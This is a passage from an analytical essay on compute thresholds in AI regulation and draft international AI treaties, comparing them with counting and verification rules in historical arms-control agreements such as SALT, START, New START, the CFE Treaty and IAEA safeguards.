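| Fall in compute needed, per year | After two years, the threshold allows what once took | Compute that matches a 10^25 model from two years before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

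At the slowest of these rates, two years after a fixed compute cap is set, developers can stay within it and train a model that would have needed nine times the cap when it was set. Under Ho and colleagues' interval, that multiple could be anywhere from 3 to 28.

The fastest rate is hard to believe over two full years. It would mean that a model with 500 million parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens, could match one of the leading models of two years earlier. Every model on the Commission's list of small examples took more compute than that. Distillation probably explains part of why the estimates are so high, since a small model that learned from a large one looks very efficient if nobody counts the large one's training. Developers also tune their models to the tests researchers use to compare them.

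The lower estimates have problems too. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains since 2012 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and found that most of them came from a change of design whose benefit grows with compute. If that is right, the drift would be slower for small models than for large ones, and a regulator could not correct a threshold by dividing it by three every year.

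Ranking models by training compute can also put models from the same period in the wrong order. Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI appears to have put more of its effort into *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the first long run, and to have applied it to a smaller model. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because OpenAI would later have enough chips to expand both the first run and post-training.

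Training-compute thresholds also miss the compute a model uses after training. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better if it is allowed to write more of them. The reinforcement learning that teaches it to do this counts as training, but the compute it uses for each answer does not. The owner can therefore make the same model more capable without changing its count.

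*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) expresses such gains as equivalent increases in training compute. It reviews techniques such as giving a model tools, or having it produce many answers and picking the best. Most improved test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold one. These figures come from other people's results on particular tasks, so they do not show that a model improves this much in general. A fivefold gain on a dangerous task would still make a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP perform that task like one at the EU threshold.

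### Critics who want opposite things

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who then led Cohere's non-profit lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work, and small models now regularly outperform much larger, older ones. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy".

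Critics agree that the EU number is out of date, but for two different reasons. One is that it covers too many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models at any given time, which a handful of companies were then developing. If tens of models pass 10^25, most of them are no longer among the most advanced, and the natural correction is to raise the number, as France and Germany asked.

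The other problem is that the threshold covers too little, because models trained with well under 10^25 operations can now do what only models above that level could do before. Raising the threshold makes this worse. Whether it should rise or fall depends on what the law is meant to cover. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the threshold should rise as the field advances. If it is meant to cover a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because that help is just as dangerous after more capable models appear.

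Defenders reply that the threshold was meant to pick out models for closer examination, not to measure danger. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute as a first filter and then choosing safety measures based on tests of the models themselves. Compute suits this role because developers know it before training begins and can estimate it easily, whereas tests have to wait until the model exists. Some inaccuracy in the filter is acceptable if a later step corrects its mistakes.

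This is a good defence of the EU's rule when the filter catches too many models. A developer above the line can contest the presumption, and if it fails, the consequence is testing and paperwork. The defence is weaker when the filter misses a model it should catch. The Commission can designate a model below the line, but it has to find the model first, and it hears mostly from developers above the line. The defence also wouldn't help a treaty that used compute as a ceiling, because a ceiling has no later step for correcting mistakes.

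The laws in California and New York have no procedure for designating individual models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside both, however capable it is. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

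## Draft AI treaties: counting chips and training runs

Unlike the laws in the EU, California and New York, several draft treaties would cap training compute for everyone. Researchers outside government wrote all of these drafts.

The most detailed draft is the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to postpone *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until developers can build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a full treaty text with definitions and numbers, which they call best guesses. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would run the inspections. The limits depend on the size of each training run:

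| Training run | What follows |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

For a run in the monitored range, the developer must hand over its code, show inspectors its data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only training methods from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause. It can also make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

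*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appears to be an earlier version. It treated 30 days of silence from the inspecting agency as approval of a training run, unless the agency asked for more time. In the later version, silence blocks the run, so delays hurt the developer.

The draft also has a deeming clause, under which unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A developer therefore cannot defend an oversized run by arguing that its purpose was harmless.

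### The reasons for the numbers

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs either. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concludes that the ceiling on training compute should be well below what the leading models of the time used, even though the group did not yet consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

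A run of 10^24 FLOP cost about a million dollars when MIRI explained why it chose that ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, had taken about three times as much compute. MIRI wanted this gap because it expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a run at the ceiling would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and surpass it after two. On the higher estimates of algorithmic progress, the gap would disappear within months.

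The limit of 10^23 FLOP restricts further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone could download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models because nobody could recall the copies.

The lowest threshold, 10^22, is meant to keep hobbyists from breaking the rules by accident. Models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Monitoring the runs above it would also help the technical body notice if training methods were improving despite the treaty.

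The draft also bans research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues argue that without this ban, the cluster size inspectors need to monitor would shrink threefold a year, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. A single discovery could shrink it faster. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

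The head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. This is much faster than passing a new law, which California and New York would have to do to change their thresholds, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it.

The draft's definition of a training run may leave a loophole. The thresholds apply to each run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training specifies whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. If they aren't, an owner could train an old model ten times with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and give it nine times the permitted compute. Inspectors could refuse, since they would have to approve each run, but a better rule would add the runs together, as California's law does.

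### Sixteen H100s

Inspectors cannot watch FLOP being used, so the draft also counts hardware. It defines a *covered chip cluster* as any group of AI chips with more processing speed or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which have 15,824 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) and 1,280 gigabytes in total.

Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on a job together. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building are a covered cluster, but two are exempt because they contain exactly 16 H100s.

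Each country would have 120 days to move its covered clusters into declared sites and register them. The register would have to list the chips' location, type, number, and serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The country would have to update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice and wait for permission before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, much like scrapped missiles under START I.

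The number 16 comes partly from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed. Sixteen H100s would then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an exempt cluster could secretly do a run that should have been monitored, but a banned run would take impractically long.

This reasoning doesn't work for the limit on existing models. At the same speed, 16 H100s, which cost half a million dollars in 2025, reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Their owner could download a powerful model and break that limit without owning anything that has to be declared.

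Lowering the limit would make it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. MIRI admits that even clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably, but its draft mentions eight as a possible lower limit. Few individuals own even 16 H100s, so the present limit would affect few ordinary people.

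### Adding up different chips

To compare chips of different kinds, the draft uses *total processing performance*, or TPP. This measure also appears in US export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a law firm's commentary on the October 2023 controls as their source for it. The formula is

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length.

The 2 is there because each step consists of two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies, and longer numbers are more precise. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The combined speed of 16 H100s is also 15,824 TFLOP/s, but only because the number of chips happens to equal the bit length. Their combined TPP is 253,184.

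Multiplying by bit length makes the score less dependent on which number format is used. The H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but each 8-bit operation counts half as much. The formula also excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

An *H100-equivalent* is a TPP of 15,824. The table converts a mixed cluster in a single building. The second and third types of chip are invented:

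| Chips | Speed of each (TFLOP/s) | Bits | TPP of each | Total TPP | Memory of each | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 126,592 | 80 GB | 640 GB |
| 8 older chips | 300 | 16 | 4,800 | 38,400 | 80 GB | 640 GB |
| 4 chips limited to 8-bit numbers | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 48 GB | 192 GB |
| **Total** | | | | **196,992** | | **1,472 GB** |

The cluster counts as 196,992 ÷ 15,824 = 12.4 H100-equivalents by speed, which would exempt it, but as 1,472 ÷ 80 = 18.4 by memory, which is above the threshold. Exceeding the threshold on either test is enough to require a declaration, so the owner has to declare the cluster. The version on the book's website had no memory test and would have exempted it.

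Scher and colleagues include memory to prevent people from spreading an illegal run over many small groups of chips, presumably because each group needs room for a large part of the model, so a group with slow chips and plenty of memory can still be useful. The owner in the example could get below both limits by moving three of the older chips to another building. The draft forbids splitting a cluster for this purpose, but an inspector who finds 17 chips in one building and three in another would have to work out why they are apart.

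The conversion itself is simple to check. It is a form of attribution, so an inspector only has to recognise each chip's model and count the chips.

The draft is less consistent about precision. For training runs, it counts the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. For chips, an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit operation. If developers learned to train with 4-bit numbers, on chips that handle them twice as fast as 8-bit numbers, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in one year instead of two, although its TPP would be unchanged.

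### Other limits, and none

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify compute limits: MIRI's and those by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The last column converts processing speeds into H100s, assuming 16-bit operations:

| Proposal | Training ban above | Licensing or monitoring of training above | Licensing or monitoring of clusters above |
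|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

The highest threshold for banning a training run is a thousand times the lowest. Miotti would also ban clusters above roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those above roughly 100,000. MIRI's draft allows clusters of any size if their owners declare them and accept monitoring.

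*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves the exact threshold to policymakers. It covers computation that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, but does not define this by today's chips because industrial equipment may become consumer equipment within a few years. A much lower threshold would intrude on small businesses and home computers. It would also need more precise methods, because inspectors who rely on samples and approximations may be unable to tell a small violation from chance variation.

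An owner can also evade an exact limit on cluster size by using fewer chips for longer. A cluster 10 percent below the limit escapes the count, yet does the same work as one at the limit in only about 11 percent more time. A limit on total FLOP avoids this problem, but inspectors then have to establish what the chips did and for how long.

A limit on the number of chips a country or company may own would be easier to verify than either of MIRI's training limits. As Baker and colleagues explain, inspectors would only have to check the declared clusters and make sure there were no others. They would not need to know how anyone used the chips. But a chip limit, like SALT II's limits on launchers, would be easier to check at the expense of counting something less relevant.

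### Counting by inspection

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a count could begin with existing technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. New chips would enter the same system when they left the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and covert sites may be hard to find.

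To let inspectors check how the chips are used, each data centre could keep a record of their work and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 95 percent of the record, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than MIRI's ceiling. The IAEA has the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants.

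Another option is to limit how the chips are connected. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading the owner's code. This would partly solve the distinguishability problem, because chips set aside for inference would have visibly different connections.

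Each proposal also leaves out some chips. Scher and Thiergart expect a treaty to name certain AI chips and exempt the rest, as US export controls do, and perhaps to exempt sites with few AI chips. They warn that exempting these sites could be dangerous, since several sites with about 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, and say more research is needed on whether these could be used for violations.

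MIRI's draft is meant to cover hardware based on what it can do, however it is labeled. It defines AI chips loosely enough to include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose, and it applies the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents to anything that could train or run an AI model. This closes an obvious loophole, but it also means that the draft's list of covered clusters includes every supercomputer, whatever its owner uses it for.

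Finding undeclared chips is harder than counting declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The estimate for 10,000 rests on one study of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better, but MIRI's threshold is more than 600 times lower than 10,000.

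Sales records help, but they leave gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the sites of only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would fill 62,500 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size that MIRI's draft exempts.

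### What a US–China declaration rule would have to settle

MIRI's draft assumes that the two governments want to stop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to this. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a less demanding bargain in which both continue to compete but want to avoid surprises. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips. Undeclared runs above that amount would be prohibited, but declared and monitored runs could be any size.

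Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, asks how to add up a training run spread over several places, how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability they must detect it, and when better training methods will make the agreed number obsolete. He does not propose a number himself.

The drafts treat distributed runs differently. MIRI's counts chips together if they share a building, a fast connection or a job. Baker and colleagues count together all the chips that one organisation controls, wherever they are. Neither rule is enough by itself. Two companies could divide a run between them and each stay below a limit based on control. MIRI's rule would cover them because their chips are working on the same job, but someone would have to discover that. Sixty-three groups of 16 H100s in different buildings could reach 10^24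 FLOP in about 12 days if slow connections did not delay them. In practice the run would take longer, but each building would look exempt to a visiting inspector.

How large a run inspectors can detect depends heavily on the threshold. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need for a prohibited run, again with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation:

| Hidden cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
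|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A site just large enough for satellites to find could complete a run banned by MIRI's draft in just over a day. Inspectors would be unlikely to interrupt the run in that time, so they would have to find the chips beforehand. If the threshold were 10^27, the same site would need about three years to reach it. MIRI recognises that higher thresholds are easier to monitor but gives this little weight, because it worries more about setting the ceiling too high. That is a reasonable choice for a group that fears extinction, but it makes the agreement depend on tracking chips. Daley's bargain also depends on timing. He writes that the other side has received "information, not a warning"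 if it learns of a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

The chip inventories and records of use that improve monitoring could also show a rival how quickly a country can bring its computers together for a large project, and which sites do national security work. Daley expects governments to restrict access for this reason. The other side would then be less certain about compliance and demand more access. Baker and colleagues are less worried about declarations of chip ownership than about records of use, which would contain companies' most valuable secrets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

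Technical work can narrow the options for a detection standard, but governments still have to choose one. In early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither figure came from a technical expert. Both were judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required the inspections.

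Daley regards training compute as a usable warning sign only for the near term, partly because reasoning models can improve without a new training run. Baker and colleagues also doubt that anyone could enforce a fixed compute limit indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences, before the same abilities become cheap enough for everyone. MIRI's draft relies on its research ban to keep its compute limit useful for decades, so inspectors would have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers as well as the chips.

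## What made the conventions hold, and what broke them

No government has adopted any of the draft AI treaties, so the evidence about which counting rules last comes mostly from weapons and nuclear material. The table compares the main cases and adds the EU's compute threshold. START I and New START each have two rows because their missile rules and bomber rules produced different kinds of error.

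| Arrangement | Unit counted | Underlying quantity | Direction of error | What an inspector must see | Who could revise the rule | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Launchers, sorted by missile type | Deliverable warheads | Too low, with a known maximum per missile | Silos and flight tests, from outside the country | Both governments | Never ratified; the US stopped observing it in 1986 |
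| START I, missiles | Warheads attributed to each type | Warheads on missiles | Usually too high | The missile's type, and its front end to check for extra warheads | Both governments, partly through a joint commission | Expired in 2009 |
| START I, bombers | Warheads attributed to each bomber | Bomber weapons | Too low | The bomber's type and equipment | As above | As above |
| New START, missiles | Reentry vehicles on each missile | Warheads on missiles | None, if declarations are true | The front end of a chosen missile | Both governments, partly through a joint commission | Inspections stopped in 2020; Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
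| New START, bombers | One warhead per bomber | Bomber weapons | Too low | The bomber | As above | As above |
| CFE Treaty | Tanks and four other categories of equipment | Capacity for a large attack in Europe | Too low; omits exempt items and anything outside the area | Each item's type and location | All parties, by consensus | Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in 2023; NATO's parties then suspended it |
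| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium | Material for one bomb | Probably too high, so smaller diversions get less attention | Seals, measurements and records | The IAEA, in practice with its members' consent | In use; values unchanged since 1980 |
| EU compute threshold | FLOP used in training | A model's capabilities | Both ways, and changing | Training records or computer logs | The European Commission | In force, still at 10^25 |

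A rule can last without working well. The significant quantity has outlived all the treaties in the table, although accounting at the largest plants cannot reliably detect the loss of even 30 significant quantities. It may have lasted partly because it never required a state to give anything up. START I expired after 15 years, but while it was in force each government could tell fairly well whether the other was complying.

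### Large objects that take years to build

The missile treaties all started their counts from silos, submarines and aircraft. According to *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021), satellites could approximate the two superpowers' nuclear forces adequately because those forces were large and fixed.

Between the world wars, the same governments tried to limit both their navies and their armies and air forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares the two attempts. The Washington and London naval treaties capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships, without inspections. Spies and press reports were enough to check compliance, since shipyards took years to build a battleship and usually did it in the open. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" on the number of ships and the size of their guns. The talks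 on armies and air forces produced no limits. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

New START's missile warheads were not visible in this way, and their total was the part of the count the United States could no longer confirm once inspections stopped.

Even when a weapon is too visible to hide, a state may be able to move it to where the rule does not apply. Before the CFE treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons, including tanks, out of the area the treaty would cover.

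### Telling one thing from another

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley summarises, ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. Fixed missiles are easy to identify as military. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts, because a fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections. Daley adds that politics also contributed to this, including disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls.

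The IAEA's experience supports distinguishing between two properties of a technology: how easily its civilian and military uses can be told apart, and how closely it is tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments can tolerate this because such plants are few and mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who measures uranium there learns little about the country's army.

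The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on strategic missiles in 1964, but they agreed to similar limits in SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later agreement, but the way missiles were based had also changed. In the early 1960s both countries fired military missiles and space rockets from similar launch pads, and by the early 1970s most of the military missiles were in silos. Either change would have made counting easier, and since they came at about the same time, it is difficult to say which mattered more.

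Counting rules also have to distinguish one type of weapon from another. SALT II could accommodate the look-alike silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk only because the Soviet Union accepted a higher count. The CFE Treaty allowed look-alike vehicles, but inspectors had to be able to look inside them.

### An error with a known size

Most of the counts in the table are wrong, but in the missile treaties each side knew whether they were too high or too low and could work out roughly by how much, so planners could correct for the error. The American and Russian governments both knew that a bomber counted as one warhead could carry up to 16 or 20, so they could calculate the most warheads the other side's bombers could carry.

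The naval treaties worked in much the same way. Espionage could not reveal that a ship was slightly over its permitted tonnage, but the Admiralty considered such violations marginal because "large excess would be readily detected". Cheating small enough to go undetected could not have changed the balance at sea.

The accounts at a large reprocessing plant do not meet this condition. The possible error is many times the quantity inspectors are looking for and can be in either direction, so they cannot correct for it. The IAEA has to rely on cameras and seals instead. The EU's compute threshold has a similar weakness, since it errs in both directions and estimates of its drift differ widely.

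The Moscow Treaty had no agreed counting rule, so neither side could tell how wrong the other's number might be. The omission did little harm at the time, largely because both countries were already reducing their forces and START I's inspections continued until 2009. If the two governments had expected each other to cheat, the treaty would have given them nothing to check.

### What applies until the parties agree

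Each of these arrangements met items that its drafters had not foreseen or could not classify. The rules that worked best specified how to count such an item until its status was settled. Under START I, a silo counted as holding a missile twelve months after digging began, even if its owner said it was unfinished. Under the CFE Treaty, a combat aircraft that a state wanted to reclassify as a trainer still counted toward the limit while another party's objection was unresolved.

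New START did the reverse for converted launchers and let the owner decide. Doing so avoids deadlock but leaves the other side with a grievance, as Russia had over the converted American submarine tubes.

A default counting rule also has to be clear about where it applies. The CFE Treaty counted equipment unless an exception covered it, but Soviet officials still argued that their navy's tanks fell outside the limits because the treaty did not apply to naval forces at all. Even so, the default gave the other signatories the better legal argument.

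The evidence that a standing commission helps is weaker than one might expect. All four treaties in the table had a commission, and none could overrule a party. The commissions dealt well with inspection equipment and site boundaries, where neither side had much at stake. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the naval dispute largely between themselves, and New START's commission never settled the dispute over the tubes.

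Settling disputes may be too much to ask of a treaty commission. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose 1961 book shaped American thinking on arms control, described compliance as a continued negotiation over what the rules meant and whether each side was following them. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher 2019) contrasts this with treating compliance as law enforcement. On Schelling and Halperin's view, a commission is useful as long as the parties keep explaining themselves to each other, even if they agree on little. New START also lost this exchange when Russia called off the commission meeting planned for November 2022.

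California's and New York's AI laws give no body the power to reclassify a model, so a model trained just below the threshold stays outside the law until the legislature acts. But even a body that can revise a rule might not do so. The IAEA has not changed its supposedly provisional numbers for decades.

The number of parties matters as well. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that simple bans usually work better than detailed rules, and that the complicated American-Soviet treaties had the advantage that only two governments had to agree. Those treaties also applied to building weapons in peacetime rather than to using them in war. The CFE Treaty is a partial exception because it had 22 signatories and rules as complicated as any.

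### Access that reveals too much

Inspectors could solve many of these problems if they could go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse this because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses to a rival. They build a model in which one state may secretly arm and another watches it. If later payoffs are not discounted, a deal deters secret arming when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

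λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the arming state gains if it succeeds, and k is what the attempt costs. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. The left side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right side is the expected net gain from cheating.

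Suppose G is 100, S is 20, k is 2 and λ is 10 percent. The right side is then 8, and the deal holds if τ is at least a third. If the state can arm twice as fast, so that λ is 20 percent, the rival needs to detect 87.5 percent of attempts.

The model also puts an upper limit on inspection. Beyond it, inspections reveal so much that the rival would do better to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the agreement. If inspections reach that limit when they can detect 60 percent of attempts to cheat, only the first deal is possible, even though both governments would prefer the second to an arms race.

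Counting rules can reduce the access needed to reach a given chance of detecting a violation. START I's attributed numbers allowed the parties to do much of the verification by satellite, and covers on the reentry vehicles let inspectors count them without learning their design. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, relied on a similar arrangement. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed monitoring one Soviet missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

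Britain's position between the wars fits the argument well. Inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and even the French thought the inspections had worked. Britain still refused inspections of its own forces because they would have shown how little it had in stock, and France, which relied on a British promise of protection, might then have stopped believing in it.

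In Iraq, the consequences of a refusal were much worse. Coe and Vaynman point out that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

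That episode also complicates one of Coe and Vaynman's remedies, which is to have a third party inspect and report only whether a state is complying. The IAEA does roughly this, but the arrangement works only if the inspected state believes the inspectors keep its secrets.

New START fits the theory less well. Russia's refusal to open its bomber bunkers looks like a case of access revealing too much, and it helped produce the rule that counts each bomber as one warhead. But Russia accepted inspections of its missiles for nine years, until the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them in 2020. In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, it refused to let them resume, although the inspectors' methods had not changed. Coe and Vaynman could reply that the same information became more dangerous to reveal once relations were that bad. If so, an inspection system that both sides accept may become unacceptable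 later if relations worsen.

Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help conventions hold. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can make a treaty easier to monitor while also making a rival's forces easier to attack.

### How much verification is enough

A government must still decide how large a risk of cheating to accept. Gallagher describes two American answers. Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues considered verification *adequate* if it could deter or detect militarily significant violations in time to prevent harm. The Reagan administration wanted *effective* verification, a much stricter standard, because it thought even low-level cheating could give the Soviet Union an advantage.

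The same inspections can pass one test and fail the other. In the earlier example of New START's sampling, a country hid 60 extra warheads, about 4 percent of the treaty's limit, and a year of inspections had a 60 percent chance of missing them. Someone who thinks 4 percent would not change the outcome of a war can call these inspections adequate, especially since the chance of missing the fraud falls to about 1 percent over nine years. They would be rejected by someone who thinks any successful cheating matters, and the disagreement cannot be settled with these figures.

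Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, finds that governments agree on verification when the important players want the treaty and believe that workable checks will not cost too much. Players who oppose the treaty make the technical difficulties worse to block it. Daley gives an example from the debate on a nuclear test ban. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity, but digging the cavity is difficult and might leave other traces. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught.

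The history of SALT II supports Gallagher's argument. The two governments found a rule both could accept even though American intelligence had no hard evidence of what was in the silos at Derazhnya. Reprocessing plants show the limit of that argument. Governments can agree to accept accounting that reliably detects only plutonium losses of 263 kg or more, but their agreement cannot make it capable of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

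### Rewarding what the count leaves out

A more general objection is that a count known to be false encourages parties to build whatever it leaves out, while the official number hides their real capability. A good deal of historical evidence supports this. During the naval treaties, governments spent less on large warships but continued to arm in other ways. SALT I and SALT II counted launchers, and each launcher came to carry more warheads. In AI, distillation lets developers make a capable small model without counting the large model used to train it.

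New START left out more than bomber weapons. Gallagher notes that it did little to constrain American advantages in precise conventional weapons and did not replace the limits on missile defences that had ended in 2002. Russian planners worried about both. By 2013 President Putin had indicated that he did not want another treaty limiting only offensive nuclear weapons.

One way to judge the naval agreements is to compare them with having no treaty. They restrained the most expensive kind of warship for over a decade, and there is no reason to think that governments would have built fewer aircraft without the agreements.

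A better answer in some cases is that the parties may have intended the omission. For some American officials, one purpose of START I's discount for bombers was to draw the Soviet Union away from missiles.

Counting weapons at a discount works only if the uncounted weapons are less dangerous and the owner cannot use the room this leaves under the limit for something worse. START I met both conditions reasonably well, partly because it capped missile warheads separately. New START kept a discount but dropped the separate cap, so the old justification no longer fitted the rule.

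The defence also fails when negotiators left something out because they had no choice. In the 1970s they counted launchers because satellites could see them, and nobody had decided that additional warheads were harmless. The defence also does not help when the meaning of a count changes after the parties agree on it, as happens with training compute.

The complaint that the bomber rule hid capability is stronger for the public, which saw only the headline number, than for governments, which knew what the rule left out.

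### Disputes, closed sites and withdrawals

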